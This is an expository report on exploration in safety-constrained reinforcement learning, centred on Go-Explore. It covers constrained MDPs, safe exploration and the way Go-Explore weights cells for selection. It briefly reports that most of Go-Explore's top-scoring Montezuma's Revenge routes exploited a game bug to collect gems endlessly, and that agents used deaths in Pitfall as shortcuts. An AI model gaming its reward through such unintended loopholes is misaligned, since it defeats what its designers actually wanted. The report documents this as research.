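# Exploration and exploitation in safety-constrained reinforcement learning: broad coverage against goal-focused search

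## What changes when a wrong move can cause a crash?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have used it to play games, steer robots and control data-centre cooling. An error in a video game forces a restart at worst, but an untried action on a physical robot can cause a crash, an unsafe event that ends the run and may damage the machine.

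The agent still has to try unfamiliar actions, because it cannot find a better way of doing a task without them. Two families of methods differ in how many unfamiliar actions they try and which ones. Novelty-driven exploration favours rarely visited states, whatever the task. It aims for high coverage, the share of an environment's distinct states that the agent has visited. This report's main example is the Go-Explore algorithm. Goal-directed exploration tries only actions that could help the agent reach a stated goal or raise its task reward. Critics of broad coverage say it wastes effort on unsafe regions that the task never needed. That criticism is hard to judge without defining "unsafe" and specifying when in the agent's lifetime safety matters.

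### One known route and a possible shortcut

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as a robot's position on a floor plan. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as moving one square to the left. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, perhaps with some randomness, and the agent receives a number called the reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and the return is the sum of its rewards (many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor). A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or probabilities over actions. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together form a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

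Suppose a delivery robot loses one point for every step. It has learned a 20-step route, but a 12-step route runs through an aisle it has never entered. The robot exploits what it has learned by repeating the 20-step route and explores by turning into the aisle. Regret is the reward it loses while learning, compared with the best allowed policy. If finding the shortcut takes one trip of 60 steps, the robot's regret is 48 points for that trip and nothing afterwards. A robot that never explores loses 8 points on every trip, so its regret reaches 48 points after 6 trips and 800 after 100. But if the aisle runs beside an open pit and a safety rule forbids entering the aisle, the 20-step route is the best allowed policy, and a robot that keeps to it has no regret.

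The simplest way to explore is to act at random some of the time. An ε-greedy agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. This works badly when reward is sparse. If the robot earns points only on arrival, random turns seldom complete a long route, and the robot gets no reward along the way to show which turns were good. It also works badly when reward is deceptive, meaning that following it step by step leads the agent away from the best solution. For example, a robot that earned points for reducing its straight-line distance to the loading dock could get stuck in a dead-end aisle if the only route there first led away from the dock.

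Count-based methods deal with sparse reward by paying the agent for novelty. The agent keeps a tally N(s) of its visits to each state s and learns from an inflated reward:

reward + b/√N(s)

The constant b scales the novelty bonus. With b = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The bonus uses a square root because the error in an average of N samples shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the bonus tracks how wrong the agent's estimate could still be. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the classic version, which counts visits to each state-action pair, and cites a proof that the inverse square root is the optimal rate.

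Plain counting works poorly in large environments. The agent sees only a small fraction of the states, so most counts stay at zero and, as *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out, every unvisited state gets the same bonus. Later methods replace the count with an estimate. One that *#Exploration* (2016) describes fits a probability model to the states seen so far and derives a "pseudo-count" from how much a visit raises a state's probability under the model. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) lists several other estimators and identifies a difficulty that such bonuses share: they change after every step, so the agent is learning to maximise a reward that keeps changing.

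The formula has no term for danger, so it gives the same bonus to an unvisited square of floor and an unvisited square at the bottom of the pit, unless the task reward differs between them.

### Writing the limit down

An engineer could subtract a large penalty from the reward for each crash. That fixes an exchange rate between crashes and reward, and few people can say in advance what the rate ought to be. The usual alternative in safety research is a separate signal, the cost, which counts unsafe events. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a decision problem with both signals. The agent looks for the policy that solves

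maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where r is the reward, c the cost, Σ a sum over the steps of an episode and E an average over the randomness in the policy and the environment. The letter d for the limit follows *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022); other authors use other letters. Many algorithms for this problem bring the penalty back in through a side door. They maximise reward minus λ times cost, and they raise the multiplier λ for as long as the policy exceeds its limit, so that the limit sets the exchange rate.

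The limit d applies to an average. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the expected cost is the probability of a crash, and d = 0.01 permits a policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred. If an agent can pass through several unsafe states in one episode, the expected number of visits to those states is at least as large as the probability of entering at least one of them. Limiting the expected number of visits is therefore more cautious than applying the same limit to the probability. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows this using a standard inequality.

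For some hazards, limiting the average cost is not enough. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Handling the last hundred glasses safely does not make it acceptable to drop this one. They therefore require the cost of each transition to stay at or below a fixed threshold in every run the policy can produce.

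The two kinds of constraint are closely related. *FISAR* (2020) converts the per-step rule into a total-cost rule by assigning a cost of 1 to each violation and setting the limit to zero. Because costs are never negative, their total can average zero only if no violation ever happens. In the other direction, Wachi and colleagues turn a total-cost limit that must hold in every run into a per-step rule. The agent subtracts each cost from a budget and may never take a step that costs more than what is left. The main choice is therefore how much violation to allow, and whether that limit must hold on average or in every run. Wachi and colleagues note that policies usually earn less reward when the limit must hold in every run.

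Neither formula represents what happens after a violation, which is much of the problem with a crash. If a scratched bumper and a fall down a stairwell each have a cost of 1, they add the same amount to the sum, though only the scratch leaves the robot able to keep driving and learn from it. Standard algorithms assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which a wrecked robot cannot do. It has lost returnability, the existence of a safe path from a state back to states known to be safe. A robot can also lose returnability without being damaged, for example by rolling down a ramp too steep to climb.

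### Three conditions behind any comparison

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of test environments, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares designed to isolate one safety problem. In island navigation, the agent is a robot that has to cross an island to reach a goal square. It can move in four directions, loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal. If it enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends. At every step the agent also receives its distance to the nearest water, and the designers require that this distance stay above zero even while the agent is learning.

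Rainbow and A2C, two agents that were recent at the time, each trained for a million steps. Both learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither had a way to use the distance signal, so they ignored it, and Rainbow began its training with purely random moves. The result shows what ordinary exploration does without safeguards, but not how hard the task would be for an agent that used the distance signal.

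An episode could last at most 100 steps, so a million steps contain at least 10,000 episodes, and 100 entries would mean a crash in at most 1% of them. That rate would satisfy a CMDP constraint with d = 0.01. But the designers' rule requires a positive distance at every step of training, so the first entry violates it. Someone with a single real robot would have had no robot left to train after that first entry. Three features of the setting have to be fixed before exploration methods can be ranked.

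Some methods are designed to make only the final policy safe, and others to keep the agent safe throughout training. According to Wachi and colleagues, algorithms for total-cost limits mostly belong to the first group and only encourage safety during training, while algorithms for per-step limits typically aim to guarantee it from the start. Zhao and colleagues observe that methods in the first group can learn efficiently because they place no hard limit on where the agent may go. To stay safe during training, an agent needs either a good deal of prior knowledge about the environment or a safe starting policy, from which it widens its range only as evidence comes in. Either way, it sees fewer states. If a method in the first group covers more states than one in the second, the difference may therefore be due entirely to the looser safety requirement rather than a better exploration strategy.

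It also matters whether the agent can train in a simulator. The hundred-odd robots lost on the island were simulated. Where a faithful simulator exists, crashes during training use up only computing time, so the argument against broad coverage is about efficiency rather than safety. But even a small mismatch between training and use can make trained agents fail. In a companion environment, Leike and colleagues had agents learn to reach a goal past a lake of lava, then moved the bridge across it by a single square. The trained agents scored −72.5 and −78.5 on average in a task where reaching the goal earns 50 points. Some ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. The test was deliberately harsh, since each agent had practised on only one layout, and training on many layouts would probably have helped. It still shows that training in simulation makes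 a robot safer only to the extent that the simulation matches the place where the robot will work. Learning only from recorded data avoids training crashes altogether, but it also rules out exploration because the agent never acts.

The last is whether the agent can be reset. The island's software puts the robot back at its starting square, intact, after every episode. In a laboratory, a person may have to carry it back, and on another planet nobody can. Some simulators can also restore any saved state exactly, which suits Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to places it has already reached before exploring further. An agent that can't be reset has to treat every irreversible move as possibly its last, even when the move leads to nothing harmful.

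Island navigation requires an agent to stay safe during training, but it runs in a simulator, where crashes do no real damage and a reset undoes them. This is a sensible design for a test because researchers can count failures that would be too harmful to cause in the real world. It also means that an agent can score well on reward while violating the safety requirement.

### Noise around a safe route

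In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) measured the effects of different amounts of exploration between none and random wandering. Their method needs an engineer to supply a baseline behaviour that is safe but far from optimal. The agent starts by copying this behaviour into a memory of cases, each consisting of a state and the action taken there. A state counts as known if it is close enough to a stored case, and as unknown otherwise.

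The agent then tries to improve on the copy. In a known state, it takes the stored action plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. García and Fernández call σ the risk parameter, because a larger σ takes the agent further from what it knows. In an unknown state, the agent hands control to the baseline until it returns to a known one. It updates its memory only from episodes whose total reward is within 5 per cent of the best so far, so that bad episodes don't degrade what it has learned.

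One of their simulated tasks resembles the delivery robot's problem: a car has to park in a garage with an obstacle in the way. The baseline takes a longer route above the obstacle. They ran 500 attempts at each setting and averaged the results over ten repetitions. At σ = 0, the car never crashed and never improved on the route it had copied. At σ = 0.0009, it still never crashed and did slightly better. At σ = 0.09, it collected the most reward of any setting, about 6.1 points per attempt against 4.75 for the baseline, but crashed 78.8 times on average, about once every six attempts. At σ = 0.9, it crashed far more often and collected less reward.

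The car's memory at σ = 0.09 shows where the improvement came from. After 50 attempts the car was still passing above the obstacle, but closer to it, with a higher chance of hitting it. After 100 it had found the shorter route underneath and kept both routes in memory. By 200 it had dropped the route above. An agent limited to disturbances that caused no crashes improved little, so in this task some crashes seem to have been necessary to find the shorter route. Past a certain point, more crashes brought no further improvement.

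The results were similar for a simulated helicopter that had to hover in place. At σ = 0.0009, it never crashed but hovered poorly. At ten times that value, it crashed a few times but scored close to the best of any method tested. Increasing σ further caused more crashes without improving the reward.

In a third task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the reward was highest with the pole upright and the cart in the middle of its track, which is also as far as possible from failure. At a fixed noise setting, the agent failed 126 times in its first 4,000 attempts and 117 times in the next 8,000, so the failure rate fell by about half as it learned. In the parking task, by contrast, a shorter path at first brought the car closer to the obstacle. The danger of exploring toward a goal seems to depend heavily on whether the real task is more like balancing the pole or parking the car.

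Two further problems limit how well σ can control safety. First, a baseline policy is safe only under the conditions in which it was tested. When García and Fernández repeated the parking task with σ = 0 but three times as much steering noise, the car crashed repeatedly, even with no deliberate exploration. Its performance also improved somewhat, because the noise took it to places it would not otherwise have reached. Second, σ is hard to choose safely. Their procedure starts from a tiny value and raises it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too high. This is feasible in a simulator, but without one, finding out that σ is too large means crashing the real system.

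The rule that separates known from unknown states is also crude, because it assigns the same risk to a state just beyond the distance threshold and one on the far side of the map. Much of the work on safe exploration uses a finer tool, the Gaussian process, which is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The user chooses how strongly the function's values at neighbouring points should resemble each other. The model then uses the measurements so far to compute a mean prediction m(s) and a standard deviation e(s) for every state. The standard deviation is small near the measured points and grows with distance from them. The upper confidence bound is m(s) + k·e(s) and the lower bound is m(s) − k·e(s), where k sets the degree of caution. Suppose that a state is safe when some safety measure is at least zero, and take k = 2. A state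 with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 has bounds of 1 and 5. Even the lower bound is above zero, so the state belongs to the pessimistic safe set. A state with mean 1 and the same deviation has bounds of −1 and 3. It could be safe or unsafe, so it belongs only to the optimistic safe set, and a nearby measurement could show which it is. A state with mean −3 and the same deviation has an upper bound of −1, so a cautious agent rules it out without visiting it. These classifications are reliable only if the bounds contain the true function. If the user assumes a smooth floor but the floor drops suddenly into a pit, the lower bound can be positive over the pit. Zhao and colleagues raise the same reservation about a controller that uses a Gaussian process to model how a machine moves, since its safety guarantee holds only if the model is well calibrated.

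## How does Go-Explore search, and is its search uniform?

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) introduced Go-Explore for video games whose rewards are so sparse or deceptive that even agents with novelty bonuses had stopped making progress. Go-Explore has no cost signal and no safe set. They tested the method on two Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. Montezuma's Revenge requires hundreds of precise actions between one reward and the next. Pitfall has 32 rewards spread over 255 rooms and deducts points for many actions. Standard agents learned to stand still in Pitfall or to pace back and forth near the start.

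### Detachment and derailment

Ecoffet and colleagues suspected that novelty bonuses fail for two reasons, which they named detachment and derailment. Detachment means that the agent stops returning to a promising area before exploring it properly. This can happen because a novelty bonus shrinks as the agent collects it. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes, and the bonuses draw it halfway through the west one. A few random actions then take it into the east maze, where every square still has its full bonus, and it explores that maze to the end. By then it has probably forgotten the way through the west maze, since neural networks tend to lose old skills while learning new ones. The unexplored half of the west maze still has full bonuses, but the agent can reach them only by crossing squares whose bonuses it has used up, so no bonus leads it back. If old bonuses grew again over time,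 the same cycle could repeat.

Derailment occurs when an agent's exploration keeps it from returning to a place it has already found. An ε-greedy agent takes random actions on the way to the frontier as well as beyond it. Suppose the frontier lies 100 exact moves away and any random action spoils the route. With ε = 0.05, the agent reaches the frontier in about 0.6% of its attempts. With ε = 0.01, it succeeds in about 37%, but it then takes a random action only once in a hundred steps, so it hardly explores. Lowering ε over training doesn't help much either, because ε is already low when the agent first reaches the frontier.

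An agent could learn to act confidently in familiar places and less confidently in new ones. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) doubt that this happens by itself, because neural networks are often overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. The usual fix is a bonus for unpredictable actions, but it applies along the whole route, so the dilemma over ε returns.

Both diagnoses began as hypotheses, and the two mazes are a thought experiment. There is somewhat better evidence for derailment, from a robot task described below.

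### One round of the search

Go-Explore counters detachment by keeping an archive of the places it has visited, and derailment by returning the agent to one of them before exploring. The archive initially contains only the starting state. In each round, Go-Explore chooses an entry, returns the agent to it without deliberate exploration, and lets the agent explore from there. It then sorts the states the agent meets into cells and updates the archive.

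Sorting is necessary because a game has too many distinct screens to store one by one. A cell is a group of similar states, and a state counts as new only if its cell is not yet in the archive. The version of Go-Explore that knows nothing about the game shrinks each colour frame to a tiny greyscale picture and puts frames with the same picture into the same cell. In 2019, the picture had 11 by 8 pixels. Two years later, Ecoffet and colleagues let the program search for a suitable size and number of grey levels, and repeat the search every 40 million frames as the game opened up. The search maximises

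H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

where n is the number of cells that a sample of recent frames would fall into, T is a target equal to an eighth of the sample, and H measures how evenly the frames spread over the cells, with 1 for a perfectly even spread. For a sample of 10,000 frames, T is 1,250, and a setting that produced 5,000 cells would have its score halved. Too many cells overload the computer's memory. Too few hide new places, and if every frame fell into one cell, nothing would ever count as new.

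Alternatively, a person can choose the features. For Montezuma's Revenge, these were the character's position in blocks of 8 by 16 pixels, the room, the level and the keys held. For a robot arm, they were the gripper's position, whether it was touching or holding the object, whether the object was in the target shelf, and the positions of the door and its latch if there was a door.

Go-Explore's coverage depends heavily on how its cells are defined, because it covers only the differences that the cells record. With the downscaled images used in 2019, it found about 22 rooms of Pitfall and no reward, then stopped finding new rooms. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to the game's many places that look almost identical but call for different actions. With the room number and position as features, the same search visited all 255 rooms.

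Once the agent is back at the chosen cell, it explores by taking random actions, without using a neural network, for 100 steps in Atari games and 30 in robotics. At each step it repeats its previous action with probability 95% in Atari and 90% in robotics, so it keeps the same action for about 20 or 10 steps on average and doesn't jitter in place. This exploration lasts less than seven seconds of play in Atari, where each step is four frames, and 2.4 seconds in robotics.

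The burst stops early if the episode ends. The program then ignores the action that ended it, since that action leads to no cell. In the 2019 runs of Montezuma's Revenge, losing a life ended the episode, so a fatal jump used a little computing time and added nothing to the archive. In Pitfall, the episode continued until the game was over. A character that dies there reappears on the left side of the room, so an agent coming in from the right could skip the hazards in the middle by dying. Ecoffet and colleagues allowed this, and describe it as a form of teleportation.

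For every new cell, the archive stores the actions that led there from the start, the state of the simulator, the score so far and the length of the route. If the agent reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score by a shorter route, the new route replaces the old one.

### How uniform is the choice of cells?

The simplest rule would give every cell in the archive the same chance. Go-Explore instead gives each cell a weight and draws cells in proportion to their weights. In the main experiments of Ecoffet and colleagues in 2021, the weight is

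W = 1/√(C + 1)

where C is the number of rounds in which the agent has passed through the cell while exploring. Several passes in one round count once. Take an archive of three cells with counts of 3, 24 and 99. Their weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so the program picks them with probabilities of 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. A uniform draw would give each of them a third.

The formula is similar to the novelty bonus in count-based methods, but the weight only sets the probability of selecting a cell, so the agent has no changing reward to maximize.

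In a large archive, Go-Explore can still start most rounds from old cells, even though its formula favors new ones. Suppose the archive holds 10,000 cells with a count of 99 and 100 recent cells with a count of 3. Each recent cell is five times as likely to be chosen as each old one, but the recent cells have a total weight of 50 and the old ones 1,000, so more than 95% of rounds start from old cells. Returning to them gives Go-Explore more chances to find anything it missed nearby.

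Every cell can still be drawn, because 1/√(C + 1) is above zero for any count. The 2019 version used a more complicated rule, which added up scores based on how often the program had chosen a cell, how often the agent had visited it, and how often the program had chosen it since it last led to a discovery. Ecoffet and colleagues added 0.00001 to each of these scores so that every cell stayed available. They report that such preferences can beat a uniform draw, but they base this on preliminary experiments whose data they did not publish.

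The default weight includes no task reward or measure of danger, so the task has little influence on where this version of Go-Explore searches. The program uses reward when it replaces an older route with a better-scoring one and when it picks the best route at the end.

The search is also not uniform over the environment because the weights apply to cells, which can differ greatly in size. If the cell features split one warehouse aisle into 50 cells and group a whole storeroom into one, the aisle will get far more visits even when all the counts are equal. Random actions make the search less uniform too, since the agent fills in places it can easily stumble into long before it reaches those that require a precise sequence of moves.

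For Montezuma's Revenge with hand-chosen features, Ecoffet and colleagues moved further from uniformity. The weight of a cell there is

0.1^(L − l) × (W + (2 − h)/10 + k)

Here l is the cell's level in the game, L is the highest level reached so far, and h is the number of neighbouring cells to the left and right that are already in the archive. The bonus k is 1 for the cell with the most keys at its location and 0 for the others. A cell with a missing neighbour probably lies at the edge of the explored area, and an agent with more keys can open more doors. A cell with a count of 3, no archived neighbours and the most keys has a weight of 0.5 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.7 if it is on the highest level, but only 0.017 if it is two levels further back.

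Levels measure progress through the game, so this rule makes a coverage method somewhat more goal-directed. It made the search much more efficient, though the search also reached the end of level 3 with the default weight, and the levels hardly change after that. For Pitfall, no comparable rule helped substantially.

Go-Explore gives a cell less weight as its count rises, so it does not pick its next starting point uniformly. The overall pattern of the search is closer to uniform, because neglected cells gradually catch up and the search grows outward in every direction that random actions can open. Ecoffet and colleagues compare an agent with novelty bonuses to someone searching a house with a flashlight, and Go-Explore to switching on the lights in one room, then in the rooms next to it, until the whole house is lit. The default version does spread its effort over places the task may never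 need.

### Getting back, with and without a simulator

The easiest way to return to a cell is to load a saved state of the simulator. This removes derailment, because the agent does not have to travel back to the cell. It also saves computation. In 2019, it cut the number of simulated steps at least tenfold compared with replaying the actions from the start. A physical robot cannot be reset this way.

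The search produces a fixed list of actions, which fails as soon as anything goes differently. If a robot slips and misses one turn, the rest of its list is useless. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore added a second phase, robustification, which uses the best routes as demonstrations for training a policy. The agent starts near the end of a demonstration and practises with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), until it scores at least as well as the demonstration did from that point. The starting point then moves back a little and the agent practises again, repeating this until it can play from the beginning. The game adds noise during this phase by sometimes ignoring the agent's action and repeating the previous one, and by making the agent wait for a random time at the start.

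Learning from one demonstration worked in only 40% of attempts on Montezuma's Revenge. With ten demonstrations from separate searches, all five attempts succeeded. The trained policies can outscore the demonstrations because training rewards a high score rather than close imitation. On Pitfall, the 2019 policies averaged 59,494 points, while the best demonstration scored 45,643.

Robustification cannot make every route reliable. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this with the busy-highway problem, in which a robot must cross a highway and the only safe crossing is a bridge some distance away. No policy can reliably cross through the traffic. But if the simulator replays exactly the same traffic each time, a series of random actions will eventually get the robot past the first car. Go-Explore saves that position in its archive, and more random actions from there eventually get the robot past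 the next car. When the robot reaches the other side, its route through the traffic replaces the one over the bridge because it is shorter. Every demonstration then runs through the traffic, and no amount of training on it produces a reliable policy.

The replacement rule causes this fault because it compares routes by score and length, without considering how often each would work. One proposed remedy is to pass on more demonstrations so that some use the bridge. Another is to repeat the whole search many times and see which routes recur. It is still unclear how often real problems have this structure, but it was not a major obstacle in the published experiments.

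Policy-based Go-Explore instead returns to a cell by training a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the target cell as an extra input and tries to reach it. Such policies often fail when the target is far away, so the agent follows the archived route cell by cell. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching each intermediate cell and 3 for the last one, and it may skip ahead by up to nine cells. If it gets stuck, its actions become gradually more random until it makes progress. Adding extra randomness only when the agent is stuck limits derailment.

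After reaching its chosen cell, the agent either takes random actions or keeps using the policy, with equal probability. When it uses the policy, it aims for a neighbouring cell that is not in the archive yet, for any neighbouring cell, or, most often, for another cell from the archive. Ecoffet and colleagues found that exploring with the policy discovered more than four times as many new cells as random actions did, on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. The advantage was absent at first and grew as the policy learned general skills, such as getting past a type of obstacle.

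This version also has a steeper selection rule, W = 1/(0.5C + 1), where C now counts all the steps the agent has spent in a cell. A cell with 2 steps has a weight of 0.5, and one with 198 steps has a weight of 0.01, a ratio of 50 to 1. The square-root rule would give a ratio of about 8 to 1 for the same counts.

Policy-based Go-Explore learns in a noisy environment and has to repeat each crossing under new conditions, so it is unlikely to build a route that depends on lucky gaps in the traffic. It could also record how often it succeeds before letting a short route replace a long one. It no longer needs saved simulator states, but it still starts every episode from the beginning, so it needs a reset after each failure. The agent is also exposed to danger each time it travels back through a dangerous area.

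### Results on two games and a robot arm

By 2021, Go-Explore had far outscored earlier algorithms on both games. The figures below, from Ecoffet and colleagues, are average scores under noisy test conditions.

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Go-Explore, shrunken-picture cells | 43,791 | 6,954 |
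| Go-Explore, hand-chosen cells, learned return | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Go-Explore, hand-chosen cells, restored simulator | over 1.7 million | 102,571 |

The human record for Montezuma's Revenge was 1.2 million, and the highest possible score in Pitfall is 112,000. Go-Explore also matched or beat the best earlier algorithm on nine other games that researchers considered hard. In all 55 Atari games tested, its search phase found routes that scored above the human average. Another program, Agent57, reached human level across the benchmark at about the same time, under easier, mostly deterministic conditions.

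The runs with downscaled images used about 30 billion frames per game across both phases, similar to other large-scale systems of the time. Go-Explore searched without noise, which was added only in the second phase, whereas most of its competitors faced noise throughout.

The hand-chosen features were another advantage, but they don't explain the gap. A count-based agent that used the same features on Montezuma's Revenge scored 12,240, hardly more than agents without them. The ability to restore a simulator doesn't fully explain the gap either, because the version that learned to return to states instead still beat the earlier algorithms by a wide margin.

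Go-Explore's broad search also found a little-known bug, in which a certain sequence of actions lets the player stay in a treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. In 51 of the 57 runs that finished the first level in 2019, the highest-scoring route exploited this bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before training their policies, and they point out that finding such bugs has commercial value for anyone about to release a game or a simulator.

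The robot experiment was also simulated. An arm with nine independently controlled joints had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. It got a reward only when the object was on the right shelf. In five runs per shelf, PPO alone found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore's search phase found successful routes for every shelf in 20 million frames. Robustification then turned these into reliable policies in 198 of 200 runs.

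The comparison with PPO plus a novelty bonus is more informative. Ecoffet and colleagues gave this agent the same cells as Go-Explore and a bonus of 1/√n for a cell with n visits, almost the same formula as Go-Explore's selection weight. The agent ran for two billion frames, a hundred times as long as Go-Explore's search, but it never found a reward and reached only a fraction of the cells.

Its visit counts suggest why. In 20 of these runs, the agent touched the object and also grasped it, closing both sides of the gripper around it. In 18 of them, the agent touched the object at least ten times as often as it grasped it, although the rarely visited grasping cells often gave some of the largest bonuses. Of the other two agents, one never lifted the object, and the other lifted it less than a tenth as often as it grasped it. The agents had found the next step but could not reliably return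 to it, as derailment predicts.

That is good evidence but not a clean test. Grasping is hard to learn under any method, and Go-Explore could load a saved state in which the gripper already held the object, while the bonus-driven agent had to grasp it afresh each time. The arm could also push the object out of reach, a minor loss of returnability. Ecoffet and colleagues had to limit the bonus-driven agent's episodes to 300 steps so that it would not waste practice after this happened. Go-Explore undid the mistake the next time it loaded a saved state. Both agents favoured rarely visited cells in almost the same way, so Go-Explore's advantage on this task came from remembering states and returning to them rather than from a stronger preference for novelty.

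### Later ways of choosing where to go

Go-Explore's method of choosing where to return is easy to replace without changing the rest of the loop, and several successors have replaced it. A close relative, Diverse Trajectory-conditioned Self-Imitation Learning (DTSIL), appeared while policy-based Go-Explore was still in progress. It also keeps an archive and learns to return to its entries. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, DTSIL first chooses cells that seem promising to explore from, then switches to the cells with the highest scores, either gradually or once it passes a certain score. Its search therefore narrows toward the task as training goes on. Policy-based Go-Explore keeps exploring throughout training, yet it scored higher than DTSIL on both games after the same number of frames. The two programs differ in several other ways, so this result doesn't show that DTSIL scored lower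 because it narrowed its search early.

Latent Go-Explore, from 2022, does not use cells. It learns a compact numerical description of each state and heads for regions in the space of descriptions that it has rarely visited. In Planning Goals for Exploration, from 2023, the agent learns a model of the environment, uses it to simulate heading for a candidate goal and exploring from there, and picks the goal expected to yield the most new information. A rarely visited state can be a poor choice under this rule if the agent would probably fail to reach it or would find little beyond it. Both methods still choose goals for their novelty, regardless of the task.

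*Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) uses a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can follow written instructions, to choose which archived state to explore from. The program describes the environment, gives the model a numbered list of the archived states, and asks for the number of the most promising one. The instructions define a promising state as one likely to lead to a solution or to more novel states. The model also picks the exploratory actions and decides whether each new state is interesting enough to keep.

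This change affects uniformity more than any of the others. The foundation model can use general knowledge that visit counts don't contain, such as that a key probably opens a door, so it can favour states that help with the task before the agent has earned any reward. But the change also removes the square-root rule's guarantee that every archived cell, however unpromising, has some chance of selection. A state that the foundation model never selects gets no further visits, and one that it classifies as uninteresting never enters the archive.

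## Why does broad coverage spend effort on unsafe regions?

Go-Explore's default selection weight, 1/√(C + 1), depends only on a location's visit count, C, and not on its danger. The program is therefore as likely to start a round of exploration beside a pit as in an open hall with the same visit count, and some of the rounds that start beside the pit will end with the agent falling in. It is less clear whether that effort is wasted, because the usual complaint combines four problems with different remedies.

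### Four kinds of wasted effort

A crash can end an exploration attempt early. If an agent dies after 20 of its 100 random steps in an Atari game, it loses the other 80, though the first 20 may already have reached new cells. Random exploration makes early deaths likely near a hazard. Leike and colleagues note that random actions cannot guarantee safety, and Go-Explore's agent usually repeats its last random action, so once it starts walking towards an edge, it tends to keep walking.

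The archive can also fill up with doomed states, from which no action can prevent a crash. For example, a car sliding on ice towards a wall hasn't crashed yet, so each new position along the slide gets an entry in the archive, and every later round that starts from one of those entries ends at the wall. Go-Explore's replacement rule could make this worse if the cells record the car's position but not its speed. A fast car reaches a given position in fewer steps than a slow one, so if their scores are equal, the archive keeps the fast arrival and discards the slow one, even if only the slow car could still have braked.

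Ecoffet and colleagues faced a similar problem in games with negative rewards, such as Skiing. The highest-scoring cell in the archive may make later penalties unavoidable, so they judged each run by its best score at the end of an episode. Their policy-based version also ends an episode if the agent explores for 1,000 steps without finding a new cell, because it may have reached a place where it can't make progress.

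Other states are off-limits, meaning that no allowed policy would ever visit them, though they may be safe in themselves. Suppose a warehouse robot can reach a safe storeroom only through a forbidden aisle. A policy's reward and cost depend only on the states it can visit, so the storeroom's contents don't affect how the allowed policies rank. Nothing the robot learns inside can therefore improve its final policy, but it does need to know which moves lead into the aisle.

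The form of the safety constraint determines how many states are off-limits. If the robot may never enter the aisle in any run, the whole storeroom is off-limits too. If the constraint only limits the average cost, and the limit is above zero, an allowed policy could occasionally use the aisle, so learning about the storeroom might be somewhat useful.

Finally, the agent may explore safe states that have nothing to do with the task, such as an empty hallway leading away from the goal. Cautious methods have this problem too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes earlier methods that gradually enlarge a set of states known to be safe. These methods explore until they have measured every expander (a safe state where a measurement could enlarge the set) to the desired accuracy, regardless of where the goal is. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration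 Using Analogies* (2020) calls the equivalent in its own setting brute-force exploration, and proposes a method that enlarges the safe set only towards the goal.

Attempts that are cut short and states where failure is unavoidable always involve a crash. But an off-limits storeroom may be harmless once the agent is inside, and a dead-end hallway only wastes time. So if a goal-directed agent visits fewer states than a novelty-driven one in an experiment, that alone doesn't show that the goal-directed agent avoids more danger.

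### Do low visit counts pull the search towards a crash?

Go-Explore might favor dangerous regions. Agents seldom survive for long beside a hazard, so the cells there could keep low visit counts, and Go-Explore gives cells with low counts more weight when it selects where to explore from next.

The formula partly supports this. For example, a cell at the edge of a pit with a count of 15 has a weight of 0.25, while a cell in the middle of a hall with a count of 99, because rounds that start elsewhere keep crossing it, has a weight of 0.1. The program therefore chooses the edge cell two and a half times as often. But this preference weakens as the program starts more rounds there. If a round counts as a visit to the cell where it starts, 84 more rounds from the edge cell would bring its count to 99 as well, even if the agent fell every time. The program would continue to favor the edge cell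 only if passing agents kept adding to the hall cell's count.

Danger itself does not increase the weight. A cell at the top of a long ladder, with an unexplored floor above it, could also have a count of 15 and would get the same weight as the brink. Go-Explore favours places that agents seldom reach, and its counts do not distinguish remote places from those that most agents die trying to reach.

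The 2019 selection rule could partly separate the ladder from the brink. It counted how often the program had chosen a cell since last making a discovery from there, and this count would keep returning to zero for the ladder while rising for the brink. However, finding a better route to a cell also reset this count, along with the total number of times the program had chosen the cell. Ecoffet and colleagues did this because a new route may make a cell a more promising place to explore from. Finding a route to the brink that was just one step shorter would therefore make the program more likely to choose the brink again.

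The bias toward unsafe cells can be much stronger in policy-based Go-Explore, the version that a physical robot would need. It weights each cell by 1/(0.5C + 1), where C is the number of steps spent in the cell instead of the number of rounds, and an agent that is about to fall spends few steps in a cell. If the agent spends 2 steps on the brink in each of 15 visits and 6 steps in the hall in each of 99 visits, the counts are 30 and 594, and the program chooses the brink almost 19 times as often.

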